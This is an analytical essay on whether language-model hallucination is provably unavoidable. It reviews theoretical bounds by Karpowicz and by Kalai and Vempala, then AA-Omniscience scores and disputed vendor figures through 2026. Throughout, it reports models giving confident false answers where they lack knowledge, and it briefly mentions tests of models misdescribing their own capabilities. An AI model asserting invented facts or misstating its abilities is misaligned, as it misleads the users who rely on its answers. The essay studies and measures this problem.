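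It must give up on infinitely many questions, since a programmer could add any finite number of missing answers by hand. As before, we can't infer from this how often users would notice, or whether the system could safely answer 99% of what people ask or 9%. The result applies to programs and formal proofs of unlimited size, and has no obvious bearing on whether a system can safely give a drug dose or a court citation. Imamura says that the note contains no new theorem of computability theory and doesn't estimate real hallucination rates.

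Perfect warnings with full coverage are impossible in some areas of mathematics and computing. But the forecast only requires a useful level of coverage, which the proof does not rule out. Experiments will have to show whether developers can train models to abstain at the right moments.

### Karpowicz's auction

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks at how a model combines its internal knowledge. The paper treats a model's components as bidders in an auction. One kind of component is an attention head, a part of the network that picks out relevant earlier words. Each component knows something, places a value on each possible answer, and pays or receives a transfer depending on the reports. Karpowicz asks for four properties at once:

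- Truthfulness: no component can gain by misreporting what it knows, whatever the others report.
- Conservation: the transfers add up to zero, which is meant to rule out confidence that no component supplied.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the answer is the best one that the reported knowledge allows.

By the theorem, no mechanism can have all four properties when the components' knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that they all hold some relevant fact in common. The proof uses the auction-theory result that truthfulness and optimality together force the transfers into a particular form. Transfers of that form can add up to zero only if the total credit owed to the components splits into parts, each independent of one component's report.

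A case with two components shows why a shared fact prevents this. Suppose each component either reports a fact or withholds it, and each distinct fact in the answer is worth one point. If the components know different facts, each report adds one point, so the total splits into a separate contribution from each component. If they know the same fact, the first report adds one point and the second adds nothing. What a report adds then depends on whether the other component has reported, so the total doesn't split and the transfers can't balance.

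Karpowicz acknowledges that this result depends heavily on its assumptions. With three components, the transfers can balance if facts are shared only by pairs. They can also balance if one component doesn't participate, if some available answer expresses the whole relevant truth, or if honesty has to be advantageous only on average instead of in every case. The paper doesn't test whether the components of a real language model meet the conditions, and the requirement that every component hold the same fact seems hard to meet in a model with thousands of attention heads.

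A second theorem uses probabilities instead of the auction. Suppose one component gives the word that comes next a 90% chance, another gives it 10%, and the model averages them to 50%. A common penalty for such forecasts is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to that word. The components' penalties average 1.20, while the combined forecast's penalty is 0.69. Karpowicz treats the difference, 0.51, as a sign of excess confidence.

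"Excess confidence" is an odd name for this gap, because the combined forecast of 50% is less confident than the first component's 90%. The gap measures how far the components disagree about the word that appeared, and it exists whether that word makes the sentence true or false. A third theorem proves that there is always a gap in a simplified version of the transformer, the standard design for language models. But Karpowicz notes that the gap's size depends on how one divides the model into components, even though the output stays the same.

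This makes the paper's title misleading for anyone who takes "hallucination" to mean a false or unsupported statement. Karpowicz says that an answer can show excess confidence and still be correct, and that the theorems don't prove every model or every query must fail. The paper's opening example shows why the theorems matter little to the forecast. A user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model has information that they were negotiating a trade agreement but none about the outcome. It could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it doesn't have the outcome. Karpowicz counts this reply as a sacrifice because the user may find it unsatisfying, but it contains no false statement and is the reply a good system should give.

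### Where the results really conflict

Karpowicz's conclusions are compatible with those of Suzuki and colleagues because the researchers measure different things. A model could be right every time and still show Karpowicz's gap. Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic (the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication) among the problems on which existing models are bound to hallucinate, whereas Imamura gives it as a case where the limit on coverage disappears. Both are right, because a program exists that can answer every question in this arithmetic, but the time it needs grows faster than the time any existing model can spend on an answer.

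The one substantial disagreement is over practice. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models shouldn't make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside help, such as a knowledge base or human control. Suzuki and colleagues reply that any practical problems with hallucination come from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument. Suzuki and colleagues are right about the cause, since a model that invents a court case hasn't run into a limit of computability. The advice from Xu and colleagues may still be good, but it needs evidence about how often models fail, which the theorem doesn't provide.

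Xu and colleagues also accept that their theorem for single models doesn't apply once a model gets information about the truth from a source outside its training examples, such as a search engine. A model combined with a fixed database is still a computable system, so a mathematician could invent a new truth that the combined system would get wrong. But the database describes the actual world, so a truth invented to contradict it would describe a different world.

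## Statistical arguments from rare facts

Adam Kalai helped develop a statistical argument that, unlike the diagonal argument, explains mistakes such as the wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for him. It gives a minimum error rate for base models on facts that follow no pattern, and the rate depends on how many of those facts appear only once in the training text.

### Prediction and invention

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start from the difference between predicting text and writing it. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People often write sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that predicts text well should offer "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program uses the same probabilities to write such sentences, nearly all of them will be false, because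 it combines people, foods and places more or less at random.

Pretraining rewards only prediction. A base model that assigned no probability to new sentences about people's lunches would predict badly, because any new batch of text will contain some.

The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training text, such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch. A model that has learned how to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that can be worked out like this.

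### Counting the facts seen once

A good predictor needs a rough estimate of how often it will encounter an arbitrary fact that it has never seen. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The method divides the number of items that appear exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. This estimates the probability that the next item will be new, a quantity statisticians call the missing mass.

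To see why this works, we can remove one item from the sample at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It will look new only if the sample contains no other copy of it. The share of items that appear exactly once is therefore the share that would have looked new.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because a collection with many of them has probably missed many others, and the model has to guess about the missing ones. This does not mean that models hallucinate about the one-off facts themselves, which a model may reproduce accurately.

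### The Kalai-Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala make the model's task easier than it really is. Every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, the world never changes, and no user asks misleading questions, because the model writes without a prompt. They also assume that, after training, all the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Then, with at least 99% probability,

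hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 6.2 ÷ √*n*

- The *hallucination rate* is the share of the model's outputs that state a false arbitrary fact.
- The *share seen once* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by *n*, the number of training documents.
- *Miscalibration* is the gap between how often the model makes claims and how often they occur in natural text. To measure it, one groups together the claims that the model makes equally often, and compares each group's total frequency in the two places.
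- *Facts ÷ falsehoods* is the number of true statements of the relevant kind divided by the number of plausible false ones.
- The last term allows for an unlucky training sample, and becomes tiny when *n* is large.

This bound can't be improved much. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude program that usually repeats a fact from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. If it picks unseen statements at a rate equal to the share of facts seen once, it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most at that rate.

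The term for facts and falsehoods lowers the bound by less than one percentage point only if there are more than 30,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact. Sentences about who ate what, where, when and why easily meet this condition, but birthdays don't, because each person has only 364 wrong dates. The term is then 300 ÷ 364, or 82 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing unless more than 82% of the birthdays appear only once.

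### A worked example with birthdays

Kalai and colleagues fixed this in their 2025 paper with a version for questions that have a limited set of answers. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 200 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A calibrated base model would state birthdays for such people about as often as the sources do, but it could only guess the dates. One guess in 365 would be right, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements would be false.

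The theorem guarantees slightly less than this. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ *E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* is a measure of miscalibration. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million, so "at least 20%" is a fair summary only when the sample is very large.

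### Why writing is at least as hard as judging

The birthday theorem is a special case of a more general result in the same paper, which connects writing valid text to judging whether a statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. The examiner looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement, and marks the statement as valid if that probability is above a threshold. The paper calls this task "Is-It-Valid", and proves that

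err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − *δ*

- *err* is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- *err_iiv* is the share of statements in the test that this procedure puts in the wrong class.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors. The threshold is 1 ÷ |E|.
- *δ* is the miscalibration at that threshold: the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's own output that lie above it.

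In the proof, each kind of mistake on the test implies that the model writes errors. If the procedure accepts an error as valid, the model gives that error a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the procedure instead rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text, and the model is calibrated, then about 30% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Nearly all of that output must be errors, because it contains few distinct true statements, each with a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|. The factor of two appears because true statements and errors each make up half of the test.

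The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as it is for a model that knows nothing about the birthdays of 1,000 people. The model gives each of the 365,000 possible statements a probability of 1 ÷ 365,000, just below the threshold of 1 ÷ 364,000, so the procedure rejects every statement and gets half the test wrong. The calibration gap is zero because the model gives no statement in the training text or the output a probability above the threshold. The bound is then 1 − 1 ÷ 364, and the model's actual error rate is 364 ÷ 365, both about 99.7%.

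The result is almost the same with prompts, except that the ratio |V| ÷ |E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

A model can also fail the test because its design doesn't suit the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because the last two words are the same. If the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models don't have this limitation. Similarly, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out "DEEPSEEK" and reliably counts the Ds, which DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do. Better models can remove errors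 like these, but a better design can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training text.

### Why the authors say hallucination is avoidable

These bounds apply to models that are calibrated in the paper's sense, as base models usually are. If a base model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, raising all their probabilities together would improve its predictions. Pretraining keeps making improvements of this kind, so the gap *δ* should end up small. Post-training optimizes for other goals, so it can make the gap large.

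In these theorems, "calibration" means that a model makes claims roughly as often as natural text does, whereas earlier it meant agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A person who doesn't know Kalai's birthday can be calibrated in the earlier sense by giving each date a 1 in 365 chance and saying "I don't know". But text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a model that answered as she does, which is what a user would want, would be badly calibrated in the theorems' sense.

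The formula allows for this exception. If *err* is close to zero while the model still can't classify unseen birthdays, *δ* must be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", and give the database with a calculator as an example of a system that never hallucinates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write more bluntly that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

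This complicates Raza Habib's forecast, which relied on preserving the calibration of base models through post-training. If developers preserved the base model's tendency to make claims as often as they appear in its training text, they would preserve its hallucinations too. They need to keep the model's confidence accurate and train it to abstain when that confidence is low.

Adding examples of abstention to the pretraining text does not remove the bound, because the 2025 theorem already allows for them. A base model trained on such text learns to produce "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears there, but not necessarily when the model lacks the answer.

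Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models with search. Their general inequality does apply to these models, because it holds for any probability distribution over texts. But a search that finds someone's birthday also lets the model classify statements about it correctly, which lowers both *err_iiv* and the minimum error rate that the inequality guarantees. The theorem about facts seen once assumes that the model learns only from its training examples, so it sets no minimum for a model that can look things up. Kalai and colleagues still warn that search is not a complete solution, partly because common scoring methods reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

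In the birthday example, a model with neither search nor the missing facts would have to leave about 20% of questions unanswered to avoid nearly all false dates. So if a model may abstain, rare facts limit its coverage, the share of questions it answers, rather than its truthfulness. The two Manifold users disagreed about whether 80% coverage is useful.

### A proof that the authors didn't claim

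The TechCrunch article *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?* (Ha, 2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledges hallucination will never be completely eliminated. OpenAI ruled out only 100% accuracy, though, and a model hallucinates on a question that nobody can answer only if it tries to answer.

Storchan's commentary in the French magazine *Le Grand Continent*, *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, goes further. It presents hallucinations as inherent in the statistical architecture of language models and credits Kalai and colleagues with proving that a bigger training corpus can't eliminate the errors. But in *Nature*, they describe hallucination as a product of training objectives and evaluation incentives "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They haven't proved the claim about bigger corpora either. The minimum error rate they derive depends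 on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, so adding text that lowers this share also lowers the minimum.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* states in its introduction that its result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". The misreading is understandable, since the title sounds like a proof of inevitability to anyone who doesn't know how the paper defines "calibrated".

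### What more data and larger models change

Training a larger model on the same text doesn't change the share of facts seen once, so size alone doesn't lower the bound. A larger model can, however, store facts from the text that a smaller one failed to store. Kalai and Vempala suspect that such failures are one reason models invent books and articles. Authors and indexes advertise publications widely, so most real references should appear many times in the training text, and the bound doesn't make invented references unavoidable.

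This improves the outlook, because false references are among the most notorious fabrications and the theorem doesn't rule out reducing them through better engineering. Most of the examples below come from Kalai et al., but the last column is an inference from their argument.

| Fact | How often the training text gives it | What could prevent a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| A country's capital, Einstein's birthday | Very often | Models already make few mistakes |
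| A reference to an established article | Usually several times | A model that stores more of what it reads |
| A birthday given only in one obituary | Once, or not at all if the text lacks that obituary | More text, search or abstention |
| An article that came out yesterday | Not at all | Search or abstention |
| A birthday that nobody has made public | Not at all | Abstention |

The share seen once falls as the training text grows, at a rate that depends on how many obscure facts there are. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections a constant fraction of the distinct entries appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. But their bound divides the number of facts seen once by the number of documents, not by the number of distinct facts, so the share in the bound can still shrink.

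For example, suppose that, in an infinite list of facts, the frequency of the *i*-th most common is proportional to 1 ÷ *i*^*k*. If a developer collects 100 times as much text from the same source, the share seen once changes by a factor of about 100^(1/*k* − 1). A share of 20% would fall to 2% if *k* is 2, but only to about 13% if *k* is 1.1. Kalai and Vempala don't estimate *k* for real training text, so we can't tell from their argument which case is closer to the truth.

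Developers also make some facts rarer when they remove duplicate documents from training text. New facts keep appearing too, contrary to the assumption that the world never changes, and pretraining can't teach a model about events that happen later.

Newer models do not always recall more facts. Storchan reports that on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions, GPT-5 scored 51%, GPT-5.2 39% and GPT-5.4 45%. He attributes the lower scores to a design that relies on search, which makes memorised facts less important. The scores count only correct answers, so the remainder includes any questions the models did not answer as well as those they got wrong.

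The bound is also hard to turn into an error rate for real users. The version with prompts assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. That seems right for users who ask about themselves or their neighbours, but someone who asks mostly about famous people will ask about fewer unseen facts than the bound assumes.

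### Later extensions

Post-training can break calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting this isn't enough to stop hallucination. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training data is true. Conversely, they prove that a model that innovates almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated.

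Unseen false statements vastly outnumber unseen true ones, and by assumption the model cannot tell them apart. If it spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them will be false, and if it concentrates on one, that one is almost certainly false. A model that makes new statements in 10% of its outputs will therefore usually be wrong in nearly all of that 10%.

This doesn't contradict the view of Kalai and colleagues that hallucination is avoidable, because their database with a calculator makes no new arbitrary claims. But under the setting's definitions, a "fact" is anything that the source of the training data could have produced, and a hallucination is anything else. Taken literally, these definitions make even a new sentence admitting ignorance a hallucination, unless the source could have produced it.

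Das and Srivastava also say that more data alone can't eliminate hallucination once a model innovates. This improves on one of Kalai and Vempala's weaker results, in which a correction term grows with the amount of training data until the bound becomes useless. But more data could make the model innovate less, and the link they prove between innovation and the missing mass is very loose. It divides the missing mass by one more than the largest possible number of facts, so with at most a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only about one false output in five million, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that this version is much weaker numerically, and present it as recovering the earlier conclusion under milder assumptions.

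They tested the idea on 2,350 short customer reviews, using simple models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The innovation rate was the share of generated texts that weren't in the training data. Human judges and four language models then decided whether each text could be a review. For every judge, the share of texts rejected rose and fell closely with the innovation rate. But the judges checked whether a text read like a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment provides little evidence about factual errors in a modern chatbot.

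Other theorists have studied settings in which the valid statements do follow a pattern. By Das and Srivastava's account, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a program given only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. Kalai and colleagues, citing this work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis and colleagues, write that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second outcome would be acceptable in a chatbot, which has to answer a useful share of questions but doesn't have to be able to produce every true statement.

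## Benchmark scores for questions answered from memory

A model without search can avoid false answers about rare facts only by leaving some questions unanswered. Closed-book benchmarks measure how well models do this. The most informative is AA-Omniscience, because it counts wrong answers separately from abstentions and Artificial Analysis has tested new models on it since November 2025. The best scores have improved greatly since then, but among the leading models, those with the lowest hallucination rates leave a large share of the questions unanswered.

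### How the test works

The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues used a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions from authoritative publications and revise or discard the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the documentation for the programming language Python, because the answer depended on one source.

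The researchers also tried the questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the test difficult. An error rate on Omniscience therefore measures what a model does near the limits of its knowledge, not how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

The test's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Few people tell a chatbot this, so a model may decline to answer more readily on the test than in a normal conversation.

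The Omniscience Index, or net score, counts +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for anything else, and gives the total as a percentage of the number of questions. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated model that maximized its expected score would give some wrong answers.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the replies. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried. Under its instructions, "1.5" counts as wrong if a feature first appeared in version 1.5.0 of a program, but a reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as an abstention, even if one of the names is wrong. So some "hallucinations" on this test are incomplete answers, and a model can guess without penalty if it says that it is guessing.

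### Scores from November 2025 to November 2026

When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Jackson and colleagues ranked Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus first, with a net score of 4.8. On the leaderboard they maintain, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 by late April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in mid-September. Artificial Analysis then revised the question set, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 on 1 November.

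| Date | Best net score | Most questions right | Lowest Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| November 2026, revised questions | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

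On every date, different models held the three records, so it is more useful to look at one model at a time. Any two of the published figures are enough to calculate how often a model was wrong, and the next table does this for six models. "Neither" combines partial answers with abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong (rate per question) | Neither | Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
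| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 4.6% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 gave a quarter fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, despite having a higher hallucination rate. It answered more questions correctly, which left fewer that it could get wrong. The hallucination rate alone therefore does not show OpenAI's progress in reducing false answers to these questions.

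Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku each gave wrong answers to 22% of questions, but Fable 5.1 was right about four times as often. Haiku still scores much better on the Omniscience hallucination rate.

### What Gemini 4 Carbon got right and wrong

Carbon's result is the strongest evidence so far that a leading model can both know a lot and admit ignorance, so it is worth showing the arithmetic. Let *c* be the percentage of questions it got right and *i* the percentage it got wrong. Artificial Analysis gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so

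*c* − *i* = 54

*i* = 0.11 × (100 − *c*)

The solution is *c* = 58.6 and *i* = 4.6. Carbon gave a partial answer or none to the other 37% of questions. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about 7% of the time.

One of the Manifold traders imagined a useful system that would be right 80% of the time and wrong 0.1% of the time. Carbon is right much less often and wrong much more often, though it was tested on questions far harder than most people ask.

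Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Most professional uses would easily meet that condition.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a much lower rate and cites an update to the leaderboard on 7 November. Artificial Analysis may have tested Carbon again in the intervening week, or Voss may have confused Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, whose published rate rounds to 4%. The 4.2% may instead be a share of all questions, but the published scores, which are rounded, put Carbon's share between 4.3% and 4.8%.

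The article uses the wrong denominator elsewhere, stating that a Grok model hallucinated on about 22% of questions when 22% was its rate on questions it had failed to get right. The conflict over Carbon's score is unresolved, but 11% is the safer figure because it comes from the firm that ran the test. Voss also describes Carbon as unreleased, so in mid-November its score was evidence about what Google could build, not about a product in use.

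Argon had a lower hallucination rate than Carbon (4% against 11%), but it also answered fewer questions correctly. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46, the third-place score. Given its hallucination rate, Argon got at most about 49% of the questions right. It was wrong on between 2% and 4% of all questions and gave no full answer to roughly half or more.

### Why the trend is hard to extend

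The lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% in November 2025 to 4% a year later, halving about every four months. If it kept halving at that pace until the end of 2031, it would reach about one in 600,000. This is not a reliable forecast, partly because the calculation leaves out a result that doesn't fit the trend.

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1%. It has only a billion parameters (the internal numbers that a developer adjusts in training), and the leading companies' models are probably hundreds of times larger. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size, so a model this small must know few of the answers. It presumably scored 1% by refusing to answer nearly every question. If we include it, the lowest rate went from 26% to 17% to 1% and then rose to 4%, so there is no consistent trend. MiniCPM5-1B isn't among the three lowest models on the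 revised test, perhaps because Artificial Analysis didn't run it again.

The revision also makes it harder to compare scores from before and after it. Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions, those that had become too easy to tell models apart, and most models' net scores fell as a result, though Fable 5.1's rose by three points. The model from the worked example in the first section gets 60 questions right and 5 wrong and abstains on 35. If the testers remove 20 questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 55 to about 44. Its Omniscience hallucination rate stays at 12.5%, because that rate excludes correct answers. Hallucination rates are therefore easier to compare across the revision than net scores.

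A testing firm has good reason to drop easy questions, since they no longer show which model is better. But the forecast is about ordinary use, where people keep asking easy questions. If testers keep replacing the questions that models have mastered, scores could stay mediocre even as chatbots become very reliable for most people.

Mistakes in the answer key also set a limit. If they are as common in Omniscience as in SimpleQA, where OpenAI estimated a rate of about 3%, they could account for nearly two of Carbon's 4.6 percentage points.

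The improvement since 2025 is unlikely to come from memorising published questions. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the questions, so a developer could train a model on them and raise its score without improving it in general. But when Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions across 86 models, the net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, and the models did slightly worse on the public ones. Developers could still have trained models to abstain on questions of this type, and that training might carry over poorly to conversation.

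Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4%. Arithmetic slips also count as errors, so the test does not measure hallucination alone. The standard is strict, because a model with a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly would have only about a 90% chance of doing so a hundred times in a row. A score of 92.4% is therefore compatible with very rare errors, although a determined user could probably still find a prompt that sometimes fails.

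### OpenAI's own figures for Astra

Two very different hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra were available in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a rate of 51%, down from 92% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a four-point rise in accuracy. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol.

Part of the gap arises because the 51% leaves out the questions that Astra got right. Astra's best net score was 44, at a slightly lower effort setting. If its hallucination rate was also about 51% at that setting, it got about 63% of the questions right and 19% wrong. The 19% is still more than four times OpenAI's figure.

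The rest of the gap probably exists because OpenAI was measuring something else. It attributed the 4.2% to an "internal hallucination benchmark", which it did not define. It listed this benchmark under alignment, beside tests of whether a model stays within its permissions, rather than with tests of knowledge. In the same post, OpenAI reports an evaluation of "capability hallucination", in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities and the means available to it. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is 2.9, close to that threefold difference, so the two are probably the same test, though this is only an inference. If it is right, the 4.2% concerns claims such as "I can open that file for you" and doesn't measure whether Astra would invent a fact such as a birthday.

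The 4.2% figure could also come from the system card's test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In that test, OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol, with the largest improvement when the models had very little time to reason. But 4.2% would be surprisingly low for such difficult conversations.

OpenAI also changed the figures after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post. On the afternoon of 3 September, the post gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from about two hours later gave 2% and 9.4%, which increased Astra's advantage from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 4.7. OpenAI had restored the original numbers by the following evening.

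An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and how the testers run it, and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimate. That is a reasonable defence for a score of 60%, but a few percentage points of noise is as large as a rate of 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are common, but that he would like companies to explain them.

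Outsiders can't check which version was closer to the truth. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. OpenAI also notes that the scores in its post are the best a model achieved at any effort setting, and that ChatGPT may behave somewhat differently. Until the company describes the test, the 4.2% can't support any claim about closed-book questions.

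### Whether general progress will bring the rate down

AI models have improved very quickly at mathematics, programming and much else, and an optimist could reasonably expect hallucination to disappear as spelling mistakes did. Some of the evidence supports this. The highest accuracy on Omniscience rose from 39% to 67% in ten months on much the same questions, and a model that can recall more facts has fewer occasions to invent them. Larger models within a family also hallucinated less on HalluHard, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

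But greater ability has often not made models more likely to abstain when they don't know the answer. An early example comes from PersonQA, OpenAI's closed-book test of facts about people. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 33% for o3, about twice the 16% of the older o1, even though o3 was the better reasoner and got more of the questions right. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Those models are long out of date, but something similar has happened since.

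On Omniscience, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models was 81% for GPT-5, 86% for GPT-5.5, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for Astra. GPT-5.1's rate must have been below about 64%, since in November 2025 it had a positive net score while answering at most 39% of questions correctly. Some of these tests used different effort settings, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, a forecaster would have expected a steady decline after seeing only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and a further increase for Astra after extrapolating from GPT-5 to Sol.

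Astra's improvement is also hard to attribute to general ability. Its hallucination rate was nearly half of Sol's, although both models scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's combined measure of performance across many kinds of task. OpenAI must have changed something more specific, most likely how it trained the model to handle questions it couldn't answer.

Other companies' models also show only a loose connection between capability and hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that in March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low hallucination rate of 22% while scoring 48 on the Intelligence Index, nine points behind the leaders. In June, arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) used Artificial Analysis' data to compare two Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94%, while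 GLM-5.2, which has less than half as many parameters, had a rate of 28%. GLM-5.2 also scored only four points below GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, and its hallucination rate was about a third of GPT-5.5's.

Jackson and colleagues concluded in 2025 that neither overall ability nor size reliably predicts a low hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, beat the newer and generally stronger Kimi K2 Thinking on net score because it guessed less.

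According to the blog post, size itself is to blame, because training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model to always give an answer. The two models it compares also differ in their training data and post-training, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. The November results also count against this explanation, if Carbon is as large as other leading models. More likely, size and general ability mostly determine how many questions a model can answer correctly from memory, while its developer's training choices largely determine how it responds to the questions it can't.

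Even measured gains in knowledge depend on the test. GPT-5.5 answered many more Omniscience questions correctly than GPT-5, but GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified.

We can estimate how much more knowledge alone would reduce errors. Suppose that by 2031 a model gets 90% of the Omniscience questions right. If it gave wrong answers to the remaining questions, instead of abstaining, as often as Fable 5.1 does, it would be wrong on about 7% of all questions, which is worse than Carbon's result in 2026. If it abstained as reliably as Carbon, it would be wrong on about 1%. Its error rate might be higher than that, because the remaining questions would be the most obscure, and a model may be worse at recognising that it doesn't know the answers to them. General progress is likely to keep reducing the number of questions models can't answer, but a very low error rate would also require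 developers to make models abstain more reliably. Sol's 92% shows that in 2026 a leading company released a model that hardly abstained at all.

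## Tests with web search, documents and tools

Developers can let a model look up answers, so they don't have to rely on it recognising what it doesn't know. This is the main argument that products can stop hallucinating even if the models inside them can't. The minimum error rate derived from facts seen only once in training doesn't apply to a model that can search.

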